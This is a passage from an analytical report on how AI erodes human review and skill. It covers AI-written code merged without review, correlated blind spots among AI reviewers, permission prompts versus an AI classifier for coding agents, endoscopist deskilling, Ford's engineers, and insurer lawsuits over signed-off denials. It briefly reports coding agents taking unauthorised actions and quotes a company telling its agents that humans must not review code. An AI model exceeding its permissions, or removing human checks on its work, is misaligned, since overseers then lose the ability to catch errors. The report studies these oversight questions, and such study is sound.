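The company's total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing had grown only 1.5 times. People were writing comments on more changes than before. For every 100 earlier pull requests there were now 310, and on the percentages above, those with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. Silent approvals rose from 50 to about 155, and changes that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Some silent approvals may have followed a careful reading. Workload explains much of this pattern without any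 automation bias, though people with twice as much to review also have more reason to rely on the AI's verdict.

He and colleagues found that changes labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. A study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code. People reviewed more changes than before, but the company handled the extra volume mostly by moving review to AI. Late in the study, the company began letting AI review and automatic approval clear some changes.

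This company was unusually keen on AI, but human review has also declined in open-source projects, where anyone can inspect the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations involved in AI and found that human review declined as signs of automation increased, even for changes with no trace of AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents in popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and by the study's counts only about 16% had a review involving a person. Maintainers may have read some of the rest without leaving a comment.

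### Faults that a revert rate misses

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because more lenient reviewers would also keep it high. The revert rate is better evidence, because staff would probably have undone more of the unreviewed changes if those had often broken the product.

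But developers revert a change only when somebody notices the fault, traces it to that change and finds undoing it easier than repairing it. They will not revert a change over a security hole that no attacker has found yet, a calculation that goes wrong only at the end of the tax year, or a fault that they repair with a new change. Code merged in April 2026, when output was highest, also had almost no time to fail before the study ended.

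When the number of changes grows rapidly, reverts as a share of each month's changes understate the proportion of changes that developers eventually undo. If the number of changes triples over a year and a revert comes two months after the original change on average, each month's reverts belong to an earlier, smaller batch of work. The proportion eventually undone could then rise by 20% without moving the monthly share. The effect is negligible for changes that developers undo within a day or two.

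The data on bug fixes are more ambiguous. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs, or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. The researchers found that developers were not especially likely to submit a fix in the same part of the codebase within two weeks of merging AI-authored work, but this test can't detect faults that surfaced later or that somebody else fixed.

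If human reviewers mainly raise maintainability problems, even a perfect count of breakages would leave out most of what they contribute. Losing them should make code harder to change over time, but developers don't revert a change because it is hard to understand. The revert rate would therefore probably stay flat in the first year whether or not the loss of human review was doing damage. The company could learn more by having engineers review a random sample of the changes that nobody read, and by checking what kind of review the code behind each serious failure had received.

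### More code than finished software

Merged pull requests are only an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Developers' coding activity rose by 40% with AI that completes lines of code, by 140% once they also had interactive agents, and by 180% with agents that work autonomously. The 180% increase led to only 50% more projects and 30% more versions released to users. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

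Demirer and colleagues explain the shortfall by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra work by AI is a poor replacement for the work people still do. A rough calculation shows how strong this limit is. Let *C* be the amount of coding and *H* the amount of human work on everything else, both set to 1 before AI. The standard formula for an elasticity of 0.25 is

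releases = [*a* × *C*⁻³ + (1 − *a*) × *H*⁻³]^(−1/3)

where *a* is the weight of coding. If *C* rises to 2.8 and releases rise to 1.3, *a* must be about 0.57. With that weight, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 33% unless people did more of the other work or needed to do less of it.

A company that believes this has a strong reason to remove human review. The size of the gain is unclear, because the estimate doesn't separate review from other human work, such as deciding what to build. Faster releases also would not by themselves make anyone use the extra apps.

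The AI companies report the highest shares of AI-written code. Anthropic generates more than 80% of its production code with its own AI, Claude, according to the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic sells Claude as a coding tool. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), an independent study, estimates that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, with a 3.6% increase in output. That study used public code, and its data appeared in January, so it is weak evidence about an AI company later in the year. Neither figure measures how much of the code a person read before it went into use.

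### Approving each step

Some of the checking happens before a pull request exists. A coding agent can run commands on a programmer's computer, and a wrong command can delete files or publish secrets, so agents have usually asked for permission before acting. Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had taken actions nobody had authorised.

Users become more likely to let a coding agent act without approval as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its agent, Claude Code, let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but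 the most common reason for interrupting was to give the agent missing technical information, and another 17% of interruptions happened because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Users who are still asked for permission approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. A 97% approval rate could be appropriate if nearly all the commands are safe. Anthropic therefore commissioned an outside firm to run a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent. Partway through, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

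Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so combining both checks would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

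Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it was about to make auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so programmers may be more careful in their own work. The company gives no false-alarm rate for the comparison, so the 89% is hard to judge. Still, the gap is large enough that asking for permission dozens of times a day looks like a very poor safeguard. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

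### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. The requirement followed a series of failures on Amazon's shopping site. An internal briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" to such changes. The Financial Times saw two versions of the briefing and said Amazon had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting about the incidents.

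Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get senior approval for AI-assisted changes, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. According to Fortune, Amazon said the engineer in that one incident had followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent drew from an outdated internal wiki. The Financial Times also reported an earlier failure at Amazon's cloud business in December, after engineers let the company's coding tool Kiro make changes. Amazon called that failure "user error".

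Even by Amazon's account, the wiki incident was a commission error, since a person acted on a machine's wrong advice. A rule that covered only AI-written code would not have prevented it. A senior engineer might have known that the wiki was out of date and caught the error.

Such a rule would take a lot of senior engineers' time if AI raised output as much as it did at the company He and colleagues studied. A senior engineer who approved the work of four colleagues would receive about 177 changes a month. Reviewing them for 15 minutes each would take 44 hours. If the engineer had only ten hours a month for review, each change would get less than three and a half minutes.

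### When one AI can check another

The software company StrongDM has gone furthest in removing people from code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the company's instructions to its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Whether that is sensible depends on how many bugs an AI reviewer finds, and on whether it misses the same ones as the AI that wrote the code.

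Yang and colleagues tested the first point on 1,000 past changes from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, at an average cost of $2.97 a change. A model released about five months earlier found 47.7%. On private code from one large company, performance dropped by as much as 25.5%, partly because fewer of those bugs were visible in the changed lines alone.

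In the study, human reviewers caught 50% of the bugs, and people and AI together caught 82.1%. The 50% comes from the study's design, which used equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers had caught and missed, so it can't show that AI reviewers are better than people. The test also didn't measure how many of the AI's other comments were wrong. The AI did find 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which is a good reason to add an AI reviewer but a weaker reason to remove the human one.

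People were better at spotting maintainability problems, and AI was better at spotting severe bugs. But giving reviewers an AI's comments may not combine these strengths. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews redirected expert developers' attention and increased the number of minor issues they found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved no time.

The second point matters most when a company replaces the person with another AI. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 changes, 50 of which contain a serious bug, and an AI reviewer catches 70% of those 50, leaving 15. If a second AI reviewer also catches 70% and its misses are independent of the first reviewer's, an average of 4.5 remain.

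Now suppose that 10 of the 50 bugs come from a misunderstanding that every AI involved shares, so no AI reviewer will ever catch them. To catch 70% overall, each reviewer must catch 35 of the other 40, or 87.5%. The first still leaves 15 bugs, but the second now removes fewer than five of them:

| Second reviewer | Bugs left, on average |
|---|---|
| AI that catches 70%, with independent errors | 4.5 |
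| AI that catches 70%, with the shared misunderstanding | 10.6 |
| Person who catches 50%, with independent errors | 7.5 |

In general, if there are *B* bugs, a share *s* of them is invisible to every AI, and each AI reviewer independently catches a share *d* of the rest, then *n* reviewers leave *B* × [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)ⁿ] bugs. Adding more AI reviewers never brings the number below *B* × *s*, which is 10 here. A person who is worse than the AI overall can therefore be the better second reviewer if they catch some of the bugs that no AI can see, but a person who trusts the first AI's approval catches no further bugs.

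AI reviewers seem to miss many of the same bugs. One run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 65.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging. Three runs with independent errors would have found about 96% between them. When Yang and colleagues had an AI combine the findings of three runs, the combined list included only 68.0% of the bugs, at more than three times the cost. Combining three different models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, gave 66.8%, no better than three runs of the same model. Part of the shortfall may be because the AI that combined the findings could discard correct ones, and because the score counted only the top five findings. But some bugs are evidently hard for all these models.

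One of the failures shows how an AI reviewer can repeat an author's mistake. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the author intended the code to do, but the code did not do it. Every model accepted the faulty line. The AI reviewers seldom ran the code to check such claims, and running code made up only about 8% of their steps.

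An AI reviewer is a better substitute for a person when it can check the code against something the code's author did not write, such as the customer's original request or tests that somebody else prepared. If the same AI writes both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding, and the code will then pass. Yang and colleagues consider review without people justified only for narrow changes with minor consequences. They also recommend that a company test AI reviewers on its own past bugs, and repeat the test as models change, since results on public projects may not carry over to its own code.

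## Loss of skill: endoscopists and Ford's engineers

People can check an AI's work, or take over from it, only if they can still do the work themselves. An organisation that hands a task to AI can lose this ability in three ways:

| Loss | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An individual's practised skill | A doctor who relies on AI to spot growths gets worse at spotting them unaided | Practice without the AI |
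| An organisation's unwritten knowledge | The engineer who knew why an old design failed retires | Rehiring, or learning from new failures |
| The training of beginners | Junior staff never get the simple cases on which their seniors learned | Years of training |

### Four Polish clinics

The best-known evidence about practised skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

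Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. As part of a randomised trial, the centres had the software on some days and off on others, so the researchers could measure how doctors used to the AI performed without it. They compared 795 colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the software arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

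The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas found, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 6 per 100 colonoscopies. This is only modestly reassuring, because the doctors found too few of them to rule out a fall of nearly half.

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less over the image when AI was on. The Polish doctors may therefore have kept their skill but picked up a habit of waiting for the AI's marks. If so, their performance could recover quickly.

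### What else changed that winter

The study had no comparison group of centres without AI during the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients who had been waiting may have been less urgent cases with fewer adenomas.

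The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But they did not know why 37% of the patients were having the examination, so they could not fully adjust for differences in risk. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not check whether busier clinics had led to quicker examinations.

The examinations with AI also suggest a loss of skill. In the months after the software arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had found without it before. Budzyń and colleagues infer that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the unassisted doctors in those trials may be performing worse than they used to. But if the winter patients had fewer adenomas, that would explain all three detection rates without any loss of skill.

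The fall also varied greatly between centres:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, in examinations without it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |

Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. That would explain the overall fall only if the combined rate for the four centres had been unusually high that autumn.

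The journal published several replies. In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less because a tool does it reliably and turn their attention to other things. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. This is possible, but the Polish study did not measure where the doctors' attention went, and none of its measures of detection clearly improved. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was designed to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

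### Later studies in Norway, Japan and the United States

A Norwegian trial tested whether any loss of skill lasts. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more:

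| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. But for the experienced doctors, the results are still consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and fade once doctors work without AI again. Most of the Norwegian doctors did about 100 or more colonoscopies in the last phase, so a brief dip at the start would barely show in the average. A hospital whose software suddenly fails would be more concerned about that dip than about the average.

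Okumura and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), looked for a decline over a longer period. A Japanese centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and over three years the doctors' detection rate in the rooms without AI did not fall. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. That claim is too strong for an observational study at one centre, and the editorial notes that developers of the AI were on the research team. The editorial also says that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, but all 19 endoscopists in that study were highly experienced.

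The largest study comes from the American health service for military veterans. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 randomly selected facilities that received AI with 97 that did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where AI was available and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% elsewhere.

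This result makes it harder to blame AI for the whole of the Polish decline. The Polish detection rate fell from 28.4% before the software arrived to 24.0% afterwards, counting examinations both with and without AI. If AI alone had caused that fall, the American facilities should probably have got worse too, but they improved. The comparison is not exact, because the Polish doctors used different software and had it on for only about half of their examinations.

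The American study can't show whether doctors' unaided skill declined, because the researchers had no record of which examinations used the AI. In a survey of 124 of the endoscopists, a quarter worried about relying on the AI too much, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The health service has since decided to buy the software for all its facilities, so it will have no comparison group for studying the question later.

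### What Ford's engineers had never written down

When an engineer leaves, the company loses access to what she knows, even if she is as skilled as ever. In June 2026 Ford executives described a loss of this sort. Charles Poon, the vice-president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that Ford had mistakenly expected that introducing AI and giving it the design requirements would produce good quality. He said the company had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers.

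Many of those engineers had left before Ford recorded what they knew. Jacobs writes in *Ford learned the hard way that AI can't replace experienced engineers* that much of their knowledge was undocumented and never reached the data used to train the AI. For example, an AI that has only the written requirements would approve a bracket that bears the specified load, even if engineers knew that a similar bracket had cracked after three winters on an earlier model.

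Many news outlets told a simpler story. In *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs*, Ziegler (2026) reported that Ford had hired 300 engineers "after laying them off for AI". The headline of Stan's *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (2026) also describes all 350 as rehired.

Ford's statement does not support this. Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* quotes the company as saying it added more than 350 experienced specialists "through internal promotions or new talent", and those it promoted already worked there. According to IBTimes UK's *Ford Says 350 Veterans Helped Reduce New-Car Problems by 21%* (2026), the group also included former employees, specialists from suppliers and new recruits, and Ford added them over about three years. None of these accounts gives the number of former employees, or shows that AI had taken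 over their jobs.

Ford (2026) gives a different number in its own account of its quality programme, where it reports hiring roughly 300 veteran engineers. Promotions might explain the gap, but the company doesn't say so. Ford has also cut about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020, and some of the missing knowledge may have left with those employees. IBTimes UK links these cuts to a wider reduction in white-collar jobs at Detroit's carmakers, but doesn't attribute them to AI.

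According to the executives, the departures made the AI worse. There is no evidence that AI led to them, so a survey of companies that rehired after replacing staff with AI would misrepresent Ford if it counted all 350 specialists' jobs as restored.

### Why Ford's quality ranking improved

Ford came first among mass-market brands in the 2026 Initial Quality Study by the research company JD Power (2026), its first time at the top since 2010. The study counts the problems that owners have in the first 90 days:

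| Problems per 100 vehicles | 2025 | 2026 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | 193 | 152 | 21% |
| Whole industry | 192 | 175 | 9% |

If Ford had only kept pace with the industry, it would have had about 176 problems per 100 vehicles. So about 24 of the 41 problems it eliminated need an explanation specific to Ford.

The veteran engineers are one possible explanation. Before production starts, they run compulsory weekly design reviews to find parts likely to fail. But Ford also put engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality under one manager in 2023, replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in those areas, and involved suppliers earlier in design. It set up a 40-person software quality team and added more than 100,000 automated tests, which Jacobs describes as AI-driven.

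Ford says its largest improvement was in infotainment (screens, audio and phone connections) and credits better software. The new tests are a more likely cause than design reviews by veteran engineers, so AI may have contributed to the recovery as well as to the earlier problems. Ford has not published figures that separate these causes. It could start by counting the faults the veterans find in designs its AI tools had already passed.

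The ranking is also weak evidence of whether a car will last. Better cupholders contributed most to the industry's improvement in 2026. Recalls are a better guide to serious defects, but they often concern cars designed years earlier. Ford issued a record 153 recalls in 2025 and had issued 51 in 2026 by about the middle of the year, according to IBTimes UK. At that pace it would issue about a third fewer in 2026 than in 2025, although Rosenholtz notes that the 2026 recalls may affect more vehicles in total.

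Ford is still investing in AI and has installed 900 AI cameras to look for defects. The veterans also have to mentor younger engineers and improve the data that Ford's AI tools learn from. If the company records what they know this time, it will depend less on any one of them. But the AI will learn only about failures that somebody has already seen, and Ford will still need people who can recognise new ones.

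### Beginners who never get the easy cases

People often learn a job on its simplest cases, which are also the easiest to automate. In the earlier customer-service example, a chatbot handled all the six-minute cases, and the average case left for staff took 23 minutes. A new employee there would have to start with problems that used to go to experienced colleagues.

The inexperienced doctors in Norway did better at colonoscopy while they had AI, though they seem to have learned little from it. After its removal they still found polyps more often than at the start, but the gain disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did only 12% of the examinations at the end, which raised the group's average.

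AI may also have held the trainees back without the trial showing it. On average, about 17 months passed between the examinations without AI at the start and those at the end. Trainees would normally be expected to improve in that time, so an unchanged detection rate could mean they missed out on learning. But Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies, so these doctors may have had little left to learn. The three with the lowest rates at the start had more to learn, but each did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to show whether AI had held them back.

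The Norwegian trial required endoscopists to have done at least 100 colonoscopies, and the Japanese study excluded patients examined by novices, so neither included complete beginners. Dominitz asked in an interview whether trainees would learn to look for the software's green boxes rather than for polyps. In another reply to the Polish study, the endoscopists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend regular training sessions with the AI switched off and tests of unaided skill.

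Employment figures are a less direct guide to this loss. If companies hire fewer young people into jobs that AI can partly do, fewer beginners get trained. But companies also hire fewer beginners when borrowing becomes more expensive, after hiring too many people in a boom, or when they move work abroad, and these causes can affect the same occupations as AI. Comparing young and experienced workers within one company controls for some of these causes. However, a company that expects a downturn usually stops recruiting before it dismisses anyone, which hits beginners hardest whether or not the company uses AI.

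The evidence would be more convincing if junior hiring fell mainly in companies that gave junior tasks to AI, and only after they did so. Even then, it would show only how many people enter the occupation, and researchers would still have to test how much they learn.

A company can cut junior recruitment for years before it notices a shortage of experts. Suppose a firm has 100 experts, of whom ten leave each year. Beginners take five years to become experts and half of them leave before then, so the firm has to recruit 20 beginners a year to keep 100 experts. If it halves recruitment, it saves money at once, and the number of experts stays at 100 for five years before falling to 95 in the sixth. Even if the firm restores full recruitment from the seventh year, the number keeps falling until the eleventh, when it reaches 70.

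This is harmless if the firm needs only 70 experts by then because AI does the rest. But the firm has to predict that five years ahead. If it is wrong, the only quick way to fill the gap is to hire experts trained by other companies, which won't work if those companies have made the same cut.

### When a lost skill matters

Losing a skill does an organisation little harm if nobody will need it again. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI with calculators, and few offices are worse off because their accountants do long division more slowly. The loss matters if people still have to decide the cases that the AI escalates, take over when it fails, or judge whether it is right.

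In takeovers, the harm from lost skill depends on how often people work without the AI. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by five percentage points when it is on, and getting used to it lowers the rate by six points when it is off. These figures are loosely based on the American and Polish results, although the patients were very different. Doctors would find adenomas in fewer patients than before they had the AI only if it was off in more than 45% of examinations (5 ÷ 11). A hospital whose software fails on two days a year would keep almost the full five-point gain.

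That average applies only if cases with and without the AI are equally difficult. Escalated cases are usually harder, and taking over can require more skill than normal work, as Bainbridge argued about industrial plants. If an AI fails everywhere at once, an organisation may also need all its unaided experts on the same day.

A person who judges the AI's output needs the skill even when the AI is working. In the American study, AI did not improve the detection of sessile serrated lesions, which can be hard to see and can become cancer. A doctor who waits for the software to mark a growth may miss one of these lesions even with the AI on, which is an omission error. The Polish study left these lesions out of its detection rate, and Budzyń and colleagues agree that any loss of skill could be greater in detecting them.

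Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work without AI and separately track performance with and without it. But if AI adds five percentage points to the detection rate and a hospital switches it off for one examination in ten, doctors will miss adenomas in about five more patients per 1,000. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) reports that many of the extra adenomas found with AI are tiny, so many of the missed ones would be too. Doctors could avoid these misses by practising on recorded examinations, provided that they search a recording as carefully as they search a patient.

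## Laws that require a human decision, and whether a human makes it

American health insurers generally pay only for care they consider medically necessary, and many promise in their plan documents that a doctor or other clinician will make that judgement. In lawsuits against two of the largest, Cigna and UnitedHealth, the central question is whether a clinician actually makes the judgement after software has recommended an answer.

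### How a computer's flag becomes a signed denial

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), appears to be much simpler than most of the AI described so far. A clinic's bill has codes for the procedure and the patient's diagnosis, and PxDx compares them with Cigna's coverage policy. If the policy doesn't accept the combination, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna. Once the doctor signs off, Cigna refuses to pay.

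The plaintiffs suing Cigna allege that its doctors did nothing but sign denials. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's summary of their allegations, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, in large batches and without opening patients' files, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, as assumed earlier for Utah, the longer reviews would raise the cost from $15,000 to $3.75 million.

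Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where each side summarised its case, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors looked at the codes, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could work efficiently because the policies already reflected the medical research. It also quotes the ProPublica article that exposed the practice as reporting that PxDx let Cigna cheaply identify claims "that it had a right to deny".

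That last point has some merit. If a policy excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who spends five minutes on the claim will usually reach the same answer as the software. The exceptions are cases where the codes are misleading, for example because the clinic entered the wrong code or the patient had a second reason for the test. A doctor usually has to open the file to find these cases.

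### What the courts have decided so far

In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case. A judge at this stage mostly assumes that the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise that a medical director would make the decision, because doctors used PxDx. Drozd rejected this reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also allowed a claim to proceed under an existing California law that lets only a doctor or another competent health professional refuse care as medically unnecessary.

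Drozd dismissed every claim for the unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six plaintiffs also lost their claims about PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that the system had not handled their cases and they offered no evidence against this. The remaining claims therefore concern a right to have a doctor decide, whether or not the doctor would have approved payment. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, and the trial is set for 30 November 2027.

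The UnitedHealth case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the government's health cover for older and disabled people. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the central allegation is that UnitedHealth used this AI program to deny care in violation of its insurance agreements. The complaint also alleges that the company disciplined employees who departed from the tool's predictions. UnitedHealth answers that nH Predict only supports care planning and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

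In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the Minnesota court dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. Both depend on plan documents that said clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions (Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). UnitedHealth asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether the tool had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused, and in March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over, at least in part, six of the seven categories of material the plaintiffs had requested (Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

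The *Scheduling Order* (2026) records that the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer in September 2026. The company wanted to add the "filed-rate" defence, which stops customers from challenging in court a price that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs had objected in their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the request came more than a year late. The court has not yet decided who or what made the coverage decisions.

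The complaint alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of more than 90%. It bases this widely repeated figure on its claim that over 90% of the denials patients appeal are reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so the reversals show that about 180 denials were wrong but are weak evidence about the other 99,800.

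Both lawsuits have survived so far largely because the insurers had promised in writing that a human would decide. Unless a law forbids it, an insurer could drop that promise from next year's documents. Drozd noted that California's law prevents this, because customers there can no longer agree to let "anyone or anything" other than a licensed professional decide in return for a lower premium.

### What California and Arizona require

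California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or another competent professional must make those decisions, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. When insurers use AI in these reviews, the tool must consider the individual patient's information, not only data about groups.

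Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. That includes a colleague or a simple rule as well as an AI, so the restriction applies even if an insurer's system is not an algorithm, as Cigna argues about its own.

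Both laws restrict denials and leave insurers free to automate approvals. This makes economic sense because an insurer that wrongly approves a claim bears the loss and has a strong incentive to find the mistake, whereas a patient bears most of the loss from a wrongful denial.

The laws also leave gaps. One Cigna plaintiff says the company refused her claim because a code was "missing or invalid", and a rule requiring a doctor to decide medical necessity may not apply to that kind of refusal. State insurance laws generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. Such plans cover most Americans who are insured through their jobs.

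### Telling a decision from a signature

A signature doesn't show whether the doctor studied the case, so a regulator needs other evidence. The time spent on each case is the easiest to collect. It can reveal reviews that were too short, such as 1.2 seconds for a medical file, but a longer review wasn't necessarily careful, since a doctor facing a five-minute minimum could leave the file open and answer email.

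A doctor's rate of disagreement with the software is more informative when it is zero. Suppose 5% of the recommended denials are wrong and an attentive doctor catches 60% of those, and so overturns 3% of all recommended denials. That doctor would agree with 100 recommendations in a row only about 5% of the time. Several hundred agreements in a row would be strong evidence that the doctor was not reading the recommendations, or that the software was wrong much less often than assumed.

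But a regulator shouldn't set a minimum rate of disagreement. If the software errs in 2% of cases and doctors have to overturn 5% of its decisions, at least three of every five reversals will be mistakes. Even if the doctors caught every error, they would raise the overall error rate from 2% to 3%.

Logs can also show which documents the doctor opened. A doctor who sees only the codes the software used has almost no independent evidence, and more time with those codes would help very little.

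A regulator could test this directly by combining these checks with planted cases. It could take 50 claims that independent doctors had found valid after reading the full files, mark them for denial and add them to the queue. A doctor who signs without reading will deny all 50. The regulator could also add 50 claims that the insurer should deny, to measure how often doctors overturn correct recommendations. Neither state's law requires a test like this, although SB 1120 requires insurers to review how their tools perform.

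### Europe's rule on solely automated decisions

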